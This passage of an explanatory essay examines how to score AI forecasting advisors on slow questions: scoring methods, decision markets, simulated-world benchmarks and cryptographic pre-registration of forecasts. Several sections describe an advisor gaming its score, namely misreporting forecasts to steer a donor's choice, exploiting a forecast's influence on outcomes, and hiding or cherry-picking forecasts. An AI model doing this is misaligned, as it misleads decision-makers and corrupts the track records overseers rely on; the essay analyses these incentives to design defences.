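A single forecast path with little movement doesn't prove anything either. If a politician will win unless they make a gaffe, a rational forecaster raises the probability slightly after each uneventful day. If no gaffe comes, the forecast climbs to 100% with almost no squared movement.

A forecaster who never revises passes the test while the question stays open, because both the movement and the fall in uncertainty are zero. A forecaster who misses half the news but reacts correctly to the rest also passes, because the test can't distinguish this from having received less news. Evaluators can look for such forecasters by checking whether forecasts respond to relevant events. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* takes this approach, comparing language models' revisions with those of human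 forecasters.

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People who revised their forecasts too much on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests a lasting trait. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair showed almost no excess movement after the researchers removed very rapid fluctuations.

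AI systems pose a problem for the test because they often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) points out that this noise makes a rational system look as if it overreacts. Independent noise with a standard deviation of s adds 2s² to the expected squared movement at each revision. If the noise in the 7% forecast about colds has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, asking every month for three years would add about 0.065, while the news from the trial should add only about 0.006. Averaging many answers on each date would reduce the noise.

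Because that 0.006 is so small, slow questions also provide little data. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main test only when total movement across all forecasts is at least 3. Reaching 3 would take about 500 independent forecasts like the one about colds, each followed until 2030.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested instead whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief will change. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, judged forecasting questions, debatable opinions and academic papers. Another model read their reasoning and estimated the belief expressed at each step. In 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject, beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned when the models reasoned step by step.

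The effect on forecasting questions was small. At each step, a belief that started at 90% rose by about 3 points more on average than one that started at 10%. Setups with more predictable revisions also tended to have worse Brier scores. Random measurement noise would have the opposite effect, so it probably doesn't explain the pattern. But this experiment studied how models reinforce an initial view while reasoning within one answer, and an advisor could respond differently to years of news.

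A forecaster that revises its forecasts can pass a revision test and still forecast poorly. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* describes a forecaster that is reluctant to change and compromises between its previous forecast and the best new one. The resulting probability distributions are miscalibrated, but a standard test on their averages doesn't detect the problem.

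### Other forecasters as the yardstick

Evaluators can also score an advisor by how close it comes to a reference forecast, such as the average of a panel. Researchers call this proxy scoring. If p is the advisor's forecast, c the panel's and q the true chance, then

(p − c)² = (p − q)² + (c − q)² − 2(p − q)(c − q)

The first term on the right is the advisor's real error. The second is the panel's error, which is the same for every advisor. If the panel's errors are unrelated to the advisors' errors, the last term averages close to zero over many questions, so advisors closer to the panel are also closer to the truth.

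Scoring an advisor against a panel's forecasts instead of outcomes would require far fewer questions. By the earlier formula, detecting an edge of 0.02 takes about 350 resolved questions, largely because the outcome of an even-odds yes-or-no question has a variance of 0.25. A panel whose forecasts are typically within 10 percentage points of the true chance has a variance of only 0.01. If its errors also average zero and are unrelated to the advisor's, 14 questions would be enough.

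The weakness of proxy scoring is that an advisor who copies the panel gets a perfect score, and nobody can score better than the panel. *AI Forecasting Evaluation* estimates that a bot matching a platform's community forecast would rank among the top 5% of individuals. Proxy scoring can therefore help improve a mediocre system, but it can't show that a system is better than the best human forecasters.

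**Reciprocal scoring** asks forecasters to predict one another's judgements. *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends using it with top forecasters on questions that will take too long to resolve. In a simple version, organisers split the forecasters into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median. Someone who expects the other group to be well informed should try to find the true answer, because the other group's median will probably be close to it.

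The incentive fails when a forecaster knows something the others don't. Suppose someone in the summer of 2026 had good reason to give AI a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year, but expected other top forecasters to say 5%. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded that person for saying 5%.

**Surrogate scoring** scores forecasts against a noisy substitute for the outcome and corrects for the substitute's errors. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) shows that evaluators who know how often the substitute is wrong can adjust a proper score so that, on average, it equals the score the true outcome would give.

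For example, suppose a substitute is wrong 20% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. A forecast of 90% would have a Brier score of 0.01 if the event happened and 0.81 if it didn't. The corrected score is

(0.8 × 0.01 − 0.2 × 0.81) / 0.6 = −0.257

when the substitute says yes, and

(0.8 × 0.81 − 0.2 × 0.01) / 0.6 = 1.077

when it says no. If the event really happens, the substitute says yes 80% of the time, so the average is 0.8 × (−0.257) + 0.2 × 1.077 = 0.01, as it should be. The correction makes individual scores noisier. On even-odds questions, it would take nearly three times as many forecasts to detect the same edge.

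For slow questions, the substitute for the outcome has to come from other forecasters, and evaluators must estimate its error rate from how often those forecasters agree. This requires many questions, some knowledge of whether yes or no is the more common answer, and forecasters who make their errors independently and whose error rates stay the same across questions. Liu and Chen report that their scores ranked people much as the true scores did on seven sets of human judgements, and came close to participants' real Brier scores in a forecasting competition.

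*Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) objects that these experiments barely distinguish surrogate scoring from rival methods. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes using surrogate scoring to reward people for judging whether scientific findings would replicate, including findings that nobody was going to test. The paper acknowledges that without the true answers, it can't say much about whether the method identified the best experts.

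**Self-resolving markets** pay forecasters according to a later forecast in the same market. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a design in which participants arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. It pays most participants according to how much they improved on the previous forecast, measured by the logarithmic score with the final forecast treated as the truth. The last few receive a flat fee.

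Suppose the previous forecast was 20% and an advisor says 40%. If the final forecast is 50%, the advisor earns

0.5 × ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.6/0.8) = 0.20

If the final forecast is 20%, the advisor loses 0.09. Repeating the previous forecast always earns nothing, so copying doesn't pay.

The final participant has seen everyone else's forecasts and has some information of their own, so their forecast is a reasonable substitute for the outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that each participant does best by being honest if everyone else is. The proof assumes that participants are perfectly rational, start from the same beliefs and each have information that is independent of the others' given the outcome.

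The evidence from practice is weaker. Srinivasan and colleagues report that earlier experiments with scoring people against their peers had mixed results. Liu and Chen cite an experiment in which participants settled into dishonest patterns more often than honest ones. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on scientific replications that the organisers settled at its final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market predicted 75% of the replications correctly, but the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results, so its accuracy is not evidence for or against self-resolving markets.

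### When AI systems share their errors

All of these methods become less reliable when the forecasters make the same mistakes, as AI systems built on the same few models tend to do, so agreement between such systems is weak evidence that their forecasts are accurate.

An example shows the effect of the last term in the proxy-scoring equation. Suppose the true chance of an event is 30% and a panel of AI systems estimates it at 10%. An advisor that makes the same error also forecasts 10% and gets a perfect proxy score of 0. A better advisor forecasts 25% and gets 0.0225. Their squared errors relative to the true chance are 0.04 and 0.0025, so proxy scoring ranks them in the wrong order.

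Adding more AI systems to the panel doesn't solve this. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of any number of them still has at least half the error variance of a single system.

A less visible problem with surrogate scoring is that shared errors can make systems look more accurate than they are. Suppose two systems are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 68% of questions, but if they mostly fail on the same questions, they might agree on 95%. An evaluator who assumed independence would infer from this agreement that each system is wrong less than 3% of the time. A similar problem can arise in a self-resolving market of similar AI systems, where the final participant may have seen a hundred forecasts all based on the same few web pages.

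AI systems also tend to propose similar indicators. Dai and colleagues found that the indicators different models wrote for the same question had an average similarity of 0.75, where 1 is the maximum. This score measures similarity in wording and subject matter, not shared forecasting errors, but it suggests that several models may all overlook the same early warning.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by including people, markets and simple trend forecasts in the panel. They can also use short-range questions that have already resolved to check whether the advisors whose forecasts were closest to the panel's were the most accurate. Neither step protects against errors that humans and AI share, as they did when forecasting AI progress, or errors that appear only at long horizons.

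*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a worldwide forecasting platform that would use several of these methods for distant questions. It recommends labelling the resulting scores as provisional and keeping them separate from scores based on outcomes. If a record preserves both, evaluators can later test which provisional scores identified the accurate advisors.

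## How can advice about a choice be scored when only one option is taken?

By 2040 we may know whether colds have halved, but we won't know what would have happened if the money had gone elsewhere. Suppose a donor can fund either a nasal spray or air filters for schools. An advisor gives the spray a 50% chance of meeting its target and the filters a 10% chance, so the donor funds the spray. Evaluators can eventually score the spray forecast, but they can't score the filter forecast because the filters were never funded.

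### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. It can be accurate and still mislead someone who wants to know what an action would cause. Alexander gives the example of asking in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. A weak economy before the election could help the Democrats win and also last into 2027, even if their victory did the economy no harm. These invented numbers show the effect:

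| Economy before the election | Chance | Chance that Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy in 2027, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | 80% | 70% |
| Strong | 60% | 40% | 20% |

The chance of a bad economy if the Democrats win is

(0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 49%

The same calculation gives 29% if the Republicans win. Both conditional forecasts are correct, and a proper scoring rule would reward them. But a voter who took the 20-point difference as the effect of electing Democrats would be wrong, because the effect here is zero.

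The same problem can mislead a party choosing its candidate. In an example from *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI gives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez a 90% chance of winning the presidency if nominated and Gavin Newsom 50%. Her higher number might rest on the assumption that Democrats would nominate a socialist only in an economic crisis, when voters would turn against the Republicans anyway. Newsom could still be the stronger candidate in any given circumstances.

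One remedy is to hold background facts fixed. In the table, the forecast for a weak economy is 70% whoever wins, which correctly shows no effect. Experts told Alexander that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional forecasts like these. Ten yes-or-no background facts produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person but manageable for an AI. The list of facts has to include every important common cause and leave out consequences of the choice, and outcomes alone can't show whether it does. For example, holding fixed a tax law that the winners would pass would hide part of their effect.

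Alexander says at least one company tries something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he consulted thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

### How an advisor can gain by steering

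Even an advisor that understands causes may have a reason to mislead if evaluators score only the chosen option. If the donor's advisor honestly reports 50% for the spray and 10% for the filters, the donor funds the spray and the advisor expects a Brier score of 0.25. If it instead reports 5% for the spray, the donor funds the filters and the advisor expects a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.09. Its record will look well calibrated because its 10% forecast for the filters is accurate and its false 5% forecast for the spray is never tested.

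Measuring improvement over a reference forecast doesn't solve this. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The existing forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths. An expert agrees about wind but gives solar only one-third. If the expert says so, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they haven't improved the forecast for wind. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. The expert's forecast for solar then improves the expected Brier score by (2/3 − 1/3)², or 0.11, but the company makes the worse investment.

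Robin Hanson proposed markets of this kind in 1999, in which forecasts for unchosen options are cancelled. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm later showed that such markets can reward dishonest forecasts. A learning system might learn to forecast dishonestly even if no one intended it. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) simulated agents that learned from their rewards. Most learned to report much as they did under a scheme that rewards honesty, but some learned to understate their forecasts selectively, as Othman and Sandholm's analysis suggests.

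An advisor may also care which option is chosen for reasons other than its own forecasting score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives the example of an expert who misreports demand for products to steer research money towards their own division. The paper proposes compensating experts when the decision goes against their interests, so that they no longer gain by influencing it. This requires knowing how much each decision is worth to them.

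### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues prove that a market can reward honesty about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If the donor will never fund the filters, two advisors who disagree only about the filters expect the same score for any given report, so the score can't give both a reason to be honest.

Their solution is to choose at random, with any probabilities above zero, and divide the score by the probability of the option that was chosen. Suppose the donor funds the spray with 95% probability and the filters with 5%. If the draw selects the filters, the donor divides the advisor's score by 0.05, which multiplies it by 20. The honest advisor's expected score is

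0.95 × (0.25 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.09 / 0.05) = 0.34

The probabilities cancel, so the advisor expects the same total as if the donor could try both options and score both forecasts. Steering the donor's choice no longer helps the advisor, because reporting 5% for the spray raises the expected total to 0.54, whichever option the donor then favours.

Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will neglect the questions that are unlikely to be graded unless every question has some chance of being graded and the less likely ones carry more weight.

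Random choice also solves the problem of common causes. A random draw doesn't depend on the economy or anything else that affects the outcome, so the conditional and causal forecasts are the same.

The main drawback is that the donor must sometimes fund the option that looks worse. In this example, the draw reduces the average chance of success from 50% to 48%. Choosing the filters only 1% of the time would reduce the loss to 0.4 points, but the multiplier would rise to 100. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that such small probabilities make scores highly variable and expose a decision-maker who pays experts by score to large losses. If the filters were chosen on a 5% chance and succeeded despite the 10% forecast, the advisor's score would be 0.81 × 20 = 16.2, enough to dominate a long record.

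The extra noise also means the record must be much longer. Detecting an edge of 0.02 with the earlier formula took about 350 resolved questions. If the edge concerns only an option chosen 5% of the time, detecting it takes about 7,100 decisions, including about 350 in which that option is chosen.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a promise to risk taking a bad option may not be credible. A health minister, for example, would struggle to justify giving patients the worse treatment to keep an advisor honest. Random choice is easier to defend when decisions are small and reversible, or when the options look almost equally good. Clinical trials already assign treatments at random because doctors don't know which is better. An advisor could forecast the infection rates in both arms of a nasal-spray trial, and the results would test its view of the spray's effect without any special weighting.

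There are two alternatives to random choice. A decision-maker can ask a single expert for a recommendation and pay them a share of the profit, which gives both the same goal. The decision-maker can then always follow the advice, but doesn't get honest forecasts for the rejected options. The paper on proxy forecasting instead proposes scoring experts on an observable proxy for each option's consequences, so their scores don't depend on the decision. This works only as well as the proxy predicts the consequences.

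### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

An advisor can also influence an outcome by publishing a forecast, but the theory of proper scoring rules usually assumes that forecasts have no such effect. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy.

Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if an advisor publishes a forecast of 0%, and each percentage point added to the forecast frightens enough depositors to raise the chance by half a point. If the forecast is p, the true chance is q = 0.2 + 0.5p. A forecast of 40% makes the true chance 40%. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls such a forecast a fixed point, because it still matches the advisor's belief after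 the advisor announces it.

But the expected Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.1p

The advisor gets its best expected score, 0.20, by publishing 0%, even though it knows that the chance will then be 20%. The honest forecast of 40% has an expected score of 0.24, which is worse. Lower forecasts make the outcome more predictable, and here that improves the score by more than the inaccuracy worsens it.

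Fixed points can also be harmful. Suppose another bank has a 10% chance of failing if the forecast is below 50% and a 90% chance otherwise. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are both fixed points, each with an expected Brier score of 0.09. The advisor's choice between them largely decides whether the bank survives, but its accuracy record would look equally good either way.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no questions, if the forecast's influence is limited, some scoring rules bring the best report as close as desired to a fixed point. The convex curves that define proper scoring rules show how this can work. For a rule with curve G, and with higher scores treated as better, the best report between 0% and 100% satisfies

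p − q = influence × (slope of G / rate at which the slope changes)

where influence is the change in q for each unit change in p, or 0.5 for the first bank. With the curve e^(10p), the ratio of the two slopes is 1/10, so the gap is only 5 points. The advisor's best report is 50%, and the true chance is then 45%. Steeper curves reduce the gap further. But this rule gives a decision threshold of 90% about 3,000 times as much weight as one of 10%, so it would be useless for judging forecasts of unlikely events.

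Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when there are more than two possible outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee reports close to a fixed point. They also find that forecasters do end up at fixed points if they treat the effect of their report as given and ask only whether another report would better match the resulting probabilities. A backtest encourages this behaviour because new forecasts can't change past events, but training on live outcomes might teach a widely used advisor to exploit its influence.

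*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. It adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes this incentive.

### Replaying simulated worlds

A simulation lets researchers try every option from the same starting point. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, ran simulated worlds to a certain date, wrote a report on each and asked 24 language models about its future. They then replayed each world about 1,000 times from that date with different random events. If a city suffered an earthquake in 300 of 1,000 replays, the true probability q was 30%. They could score a forecast f immediately by its squared distance from the true probability, (f − q)², so the score didn't depend on the luck of a single outcome.

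| Simulator | Worlds | Typical question | Models that beat a simple forecast based on the other worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropolis, a city-building game | 15 cities | Will a tornado strike within five years? | 17 of 24 |
| FreeCiv, a strategy game | 8 games | Will these two civilisations be at war? | 0 of 24 |
| Starsim, a disease model | 4 outbreaks | How many people will catch the disease by day 40? | 19 of 24 |

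For the two games, the last column covers questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%. For Starsim, it covers forecasts without vaccination.

The models had no search tools and mostly ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so these results may understate what a full forecasting system could do. More reasoning helped only a little in a small check on 200 FreeCiv questions. Five of seven models improved, but all seven still did worse than forecasting 50% every time.

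All 24 models overestimated rare events in Micropolis. The true probabilities averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. This is partly because Lee and colleagues used the replays to pick events with true probabilities of 5% or less, and the models didn't have that information. In FreeCiv, the true probability of rare events averaged 2%, but even the base rate from other games averaged 17% on these events, and the models averaged 21%.

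The size of the error also depended on the prompt. In a test of eight models, forecasts for rare events were on average 15 points too high when each prompt contained one question and 7 points too high when it contained 50. GPT-5 Mini answered about a quarter of the single-question prompts with exactly 65%, the same value as the example in the formatting instructions (0.65). A track record therefore needs to identify the prompt as well as the model.

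Lee and colleagues tested conditional forecasts by revealing one later event in a FreeCiv game, such as a civilisation losing three cities, and asking the same question again. When the event should have moved the forecast by more than 5 points, the models moved in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But their forecasts changed by 18 points on average, while the true probabilities changed by only 7. Some moved too far and others not far enough, and on average the revisions did not improve accuracy.

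The larger problem was the models' original forecasts. After learning the new fact, the models had an average squared error of 0.119. A forecaster who ignored the fact but knew the correct original probability would have had an error of 0.015.

The vaccination experiments tested causal forecasts. Each outbreak was simulated in a population of 5,000. A model read about the first 20 days and forecast the number of new infections by days 40 and 60, with and without a campaign on day 21 that vaccinated 25%, 50% or 90% of the population. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a simple forecast that ignored the vaccine, and 22 of them did better than they would have by repeating their own forecasts for an unvaccinated population.

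The models therefore made some use of cause and effect, but the task was easier than giving most real advice. The prompt stated that the vaccine reduced the chance of infection per exposure by 95%, whereas a donor considering a nasal spray usually doesn't know how well it works. Even without vaccination, only 7 of the 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used only numbers from the report.

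### How far the simulations carry over

One error, setting upper quartiles too low, did reappear in real data. Lee and colleagues asked models for an upper quartile, a value that the outcome should exceed at most 25% of the time. In FreeCiv, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded it 55.8% of the time, averaged across the 24 models. They then tested 28 models on historical measles cases in American states, from seasons that began between 1928 and 1962. Twenty weeks ahead, outcomes exceeded the upper quartiles 82.3% of the time, and every model's upper quartiles were biased in the same direction.

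This is useful evidence that a simulation can reveal a real weakness. But measles cases and most of the FreeCiv quantities can grow quickly, so the result may not apply to slow-moving quantities such as national borders. The measles data cover 1,339 state-season combinations but only 35 seasons, and outbreaks in neighbouring states are probably related. Twenty weeks is also much shorter than the horizon of a forecast for 2040.

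Lee and colleagues also compared the models' overall rankings in the simulations with their rankings on live benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.

| Live benchmark | Correlation with simulation ranking | After allowing for general capability |
|---|---|---|
| FutureEval | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Prophet Arena | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| ForecastBench | 0.37 | −0.25 |

The correlations in the first two rows could be high largely because more capable models do better on most tests. The last column adjusts for this with a general index of AI capability, and all three of its 95% intervals include zero. The simulations may measure a separate forecasting skill, but these comparisons don't show that they do. The weak result for ForecastBench is also uncertain, because it is based on 17 models and its interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.8.

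A model's score also doesn't separate poor judgement from missing information. The replays start from the complete state of the simulated world, but the models get only a written summary, so no forecaster could be expected to match the true probabilities exactly. Still, the epidemic equations show that most models could have done better with the information they had.

For advice about choices, the most important missing test is whether a model confuses conditional and causal questions. ForecastBench-Sim tests conditional forecasts in FreeCiv and causal ones in Starsim, so it can't compare a model's conditional and causal forecasts of the same event. Researchers could make this comparison in FreeCiv by asking a model how a civilisation will fare if a war breaks out in normal play, and how it will fare if researchers load the saved game and start the war themselves. The correct answers could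 differ because weak civilisations may be more likely to be attacked. Researchers could find both answers by replaying the game.

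## How can anyone check that predictions were made in time and none were hidden?

Scoring a record is of little use if the record is false. A company could write a forecast after the event and give it an earlier date, reword a question once the answer was clear, or delete its worst forecasts. Pre-registration makes this harder, because the forecaster publishes a dated record of questions, forecasts and scoring rules before anyone knows the outcomes. Cryptography can prove the date but not that the record is complete. Completeness depends on rules about who may enter and what they must reveal.

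### What a registration must contain

A good registration lets a stranger score the forecast ten years later without contacting the forecaster. Here is an invented example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a nasal spray that prevents respiratory infections caused by at least two different families of virus? |
| Source and rule | Yes if the FDA's public records show a full approval within the dates below and the approved label names both families. Emergency authorisations don't count. Otherwise no. |
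| Probability | 12% |
| Horizon | Ten years, from 15 January 2027 to 15 January 2037. Scoring takes place on the last day, even if an approval comes sooner. |
| System version | Advisor 3.1, model snapshot of 4 January 2027, median of 20 answers, with prompts and settings attached |
| Inputs allowed | Web pages available on the forecast date, with saved copies. No market prices and no human edits. |
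| Scoring rule | Brier score, and edge over a reference forecast of 5% registered the same day. A forecast that the entrant fails to reveal scores 1, the worst possible. |
| Ambiguous cases | If another agency takes over approvals, its records count. Three arbiters who haven't seen the forecast settle disputes by majority. If the records no longer exist, the question is void but stays on the public list. |

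If the FDA approves such a spray, the advisor's edge will be (0.05 − 1)² − (0.12 − 1)² = 0.128. If it doesn't, the edge will be 0.05² − 0.12² = −0.012.

The words "two different families" exclude the nasal flu vaccine already on sale. The fixed scoring date prevents the bias described earlier, in which only early yes answers get scored. The forecaster also has to choose the scoring rule in advance. Two proper rules can rank the same forecasters differently, so the owner of a record could pick the more flattering one if the choice were made afterward.

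An advisor that later changes its 12% forecast should add a new entry and leave the old one in place. If it registers many questions, it should also state in advance which average it will report as its main result. Otherwise it could report only the subject on which it happened to do well.

The system version is the hardest item to verify. If a company keeps its model private, outsiders have to trust that the named version gave the answer. The methods below can show when a forecast existed, but not whether an AI or a person wrote it.

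### Hashes and salts

A forecaster who wants to keep a forecast private for a while can publish a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the forecast without revealing it. A hash function computes the fingerprint by turning a file of any length into a string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. For a file containing only "Hello World!" and a line break, the string begins 03ba204e. Changing one character of the file would produce a very different string.

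Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a forecaster who has published the hash of a forecast can't later substitute a different forecast. Anyone who has the forecast file can compute its hash and check that it matches the published one.

A hash hides a forecast only if the hashed text is hard to guess. If the wording of the question is public and forecasts are whole-number percentages, a rival could hash all 101 possible entries from 0% to 100% and see which one matches. The forecaster can prevent this by adding a salt, a long random string, to the forecast before hashing it. A 32-byte salt has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many to try. To reveal the forecast, the forecaster publishes the number and the salt, and anyone can recompute the hash.

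### Proving the date

The forecaster still has to prove when the hash existed. One way is to pay a timestamp authority, as described in *RFC 3161* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), an internet standard. The forecaster sends only the hash, so the authority never sees the forecast. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result with a secret key and sends it back as a token. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

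This works if the authority is honest. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, sought to prevent a dishonest one from issuing false dates. In their first scheme, each certificate includes information from the one before it, so the authority could not insert a back-dated forecast without changing later certificates that other customers already hold. They acknowledged that the authority could still fabricate a chain of certificates long enough to exhaust a suspicious checker. A later paper by Just, *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures*, demonstrated a collusion attack on the scheme.

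Their second scheme uses the hash to select witnesses, who each sign and date it. If a tenth of all potential witnesses are dishonest and each hash selects 20 witnesses, a forger would have to try about 10²⁰ documents to find one whose witnesses were all willing to sign a false date.

Another solution is to publish the hash so widely that nobody can alter it. Printing every hash in a newspaper would be expensive, so *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) proposed combining many hashes into one with a structure now known as a Merkle tree. Suppose four forecasters submit hashes A, B, C and D. The service hashes A and B together to get E, C and D to get F, and E and F to get a single value called the root. Publishing the root fixes all four forecasts. The first forecaster needs to keep only B and F as proof, since anyone can combine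 A with B to get E, and E with F to get the root. Each proof needs ten extra hashes for 1,024 forecasts and 20 for about a million.

The free service OpenTimestamps applies this method to Bitcoin, whose public ledger is copied around the world. It gathers hashes into a tree and places the root in a Bitcoin transaction. Peter Todd, the Bitcoin developer who created the service, says the recorded time is very likely accurate to within two or three hours and almost certainly to within a day. That is precise enough for a ten-year forecast, but not for a question that resolves within hours.

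### Keeping a proof valid for ten years

Cryptographic methods can fail before a slow question resolves. In *Sealed Predictions*, George, a pseudonymous developer, quotes a forum user who published only the SHA-1 hash of a prediction in January 2011. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so confidence in the function would not have lasted until a ten-year forecast sealed in 2011 resolved.

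Someone who steals an authority's signing key can produce tokens with any date, and Adams and colleagues warn that nobody can then trust a token signed with that key. They suggest keeping a log of all tokens or getting tokens from two authorities. Even a key that is never stolen has a limited life, so they recommend stamping old tokens again.

Bayer and colleagues explain that a forecaster should renew a timestamp by using a newer method to stamp the forecast and its old certificate together, before the old method breaks. Haber and Stornetta had first suggested stamping only the certificate, but it contains just the old hash. If someone learned to make two files with the same hash, either file would fit the certificate.

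Anyone using OpenTimestamps also needs to download the full proof. The service returns a provisional timestamp within about a second, but the full proof, which links the timestamp to Bitcoin, takes a few hours to complete and is initially stored on a public server. A forecaster who never downloads it will need that server to still be running if someone checks the prediction in 2037.

### How Foresight Arena does it

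Foresight Arena, the test by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov that scores AI agents against market prices, runs these steps through smart contracts, which are programs on a public blockchain. A round has about seven yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and proceeds as follows:

1. The agent chooses a probability for each question, in hundredths of a percentage point. It hashes the round number, all its probabilities and a 32-byte salt together, and submits the hash before the deadline.
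2. After the deadline, the system records the market prices that will serve as the reference. Agents then reveal their probabilities and salts.
3. The contract recomputes each hash and checks it against the one submitted earlier.
4. When the reveal period ends, anyone can tell the contract to read the outcomes from the system that settles Polymarket's own bets. The contract then calculates the scores.

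Agents can't see one another's forecasts before the deadline, and anyone can repeat the scoring later. Because one hash covers the whole round, an agent can't reveal only its good forecasts from that round.

The hash as described doesn't include the agent's address, so a rival could submit a copy of another agent's hash, wait for that agent to reveal its numbers and salt, and then reveal the same ones. Including the address in the hash or rejecting duplicate hashes would prevent this.

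When the contract calculates scores, it also omits any market that hasn't resolved. To avoid the same bias, a long-range version would have to wait until the closing date.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say their system produces a track record that "cannot be falsified or selectively reported". The claim about falsification is plausible, but the one about selective reporting isn't, because anyone with a blockchain address can register. The limit of one entry per agent per round doesn't stop a person from registering many agents, and the paper describes no penalty for an agent that commits to a prediction and never reveals it.

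According to the paper's results section, its numbers come from a simulation and the model names are placeholders. The paper therefore provides no evidence about how well the five leading models forecast, even though its abstract describes a live evaluation of them over 50 rounds.

### One perfect forecast out of 1,024

Ten yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers. Someone who knows nothing about the topics can write out all 1,024 sets, add a different salt to each and timestamp every hash. When the outcomes are known, exactly one set will be correct. The person can then reveal that set, with a genuine timestamp from before the events, and not mention the other 1,023.

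A Merkle tree makes this trick easier to carry out and harder to notice, because all 1,024 hashes fit under a single root that doesn't show how many there are. RFC 3161 tokens don't expose the trick either, because the standard forbids authorities from naming the requester, so a collection of tokens doesn't show how many one company has obtained. In Peter Todd's simple example of the same problem, a person who expects a dispute about what a colleague said could timestamp two conflicting chat logs and later produce whichever one helps.

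Entering an agent for every possible combination of outcomes guarantees one perfect score, but this is practical only when there are few questions. In Foresight Arena, 128 agents would be enough for a seven-question round, but no one could cover all the combinations over 50 rounds. A company can still run 100 versions of its system and publish the best record. As shown earlier, the best of 100 advisors with no skill will typically appear to beat the market by 0.02 over 350 questions.

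Hiding individual forecasts is just as effective. Suppose an advisor gives a 70% chance to each of 100 events, and 50 of them happen. Its Brier score is 0.29, worse than if it had answered 50% every time. If it hides 29 of its 50 forecasts for events that didn't happen, 71 forecasts remain, and 50 of those events, or 70%, happened. The advisor now appears almost perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21.

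### Defences against hidden forecasts

A registry can start by checking who each person or company is and allowing each of them one identity. Companies will have legitimate reasons to test several systems, so the registry could let them enter several, as long as it lists every version under the same owner.

Someone other than the entrants should also choose the questions. An advisor that writes its own questions can choose easy ones or drop a subject after a bad start. ForecastBench avoids this by sending every team the same list, but that doesn't stop one person from submitting many answers under different names.

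The registry then needs to publish a count of each entrant's submissions. It could number an entrant's commitments and include the hash of each one in the next, so that a missing entry would leave a visible gap. Haber and Stornetta suggested that businesses do something similar by adding the hash of each new document to a daily log and timestamping the log. People could later use the log to check whether anyone had destroyed a document.

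A registry that counts commitments also needs to ensure that they are opened, because entrants could otherwise leave some sealed. On George's service, users write a prediction and choose a release date, and the service stores an encrypted copy and publishes it automatically on that date. George doesn't let users delete predictions, to stop them from making many similar claims and keeping only those that come true. But the server receives each prediction unencrypted, and George could decrypt one early. One person also runs the service, so publishing a ten-year prediction depends on that person keeping the service online. A larger registry could divide the decryption key among five organisations so that any three could open a forecast together, but one or two couldn't open it early.

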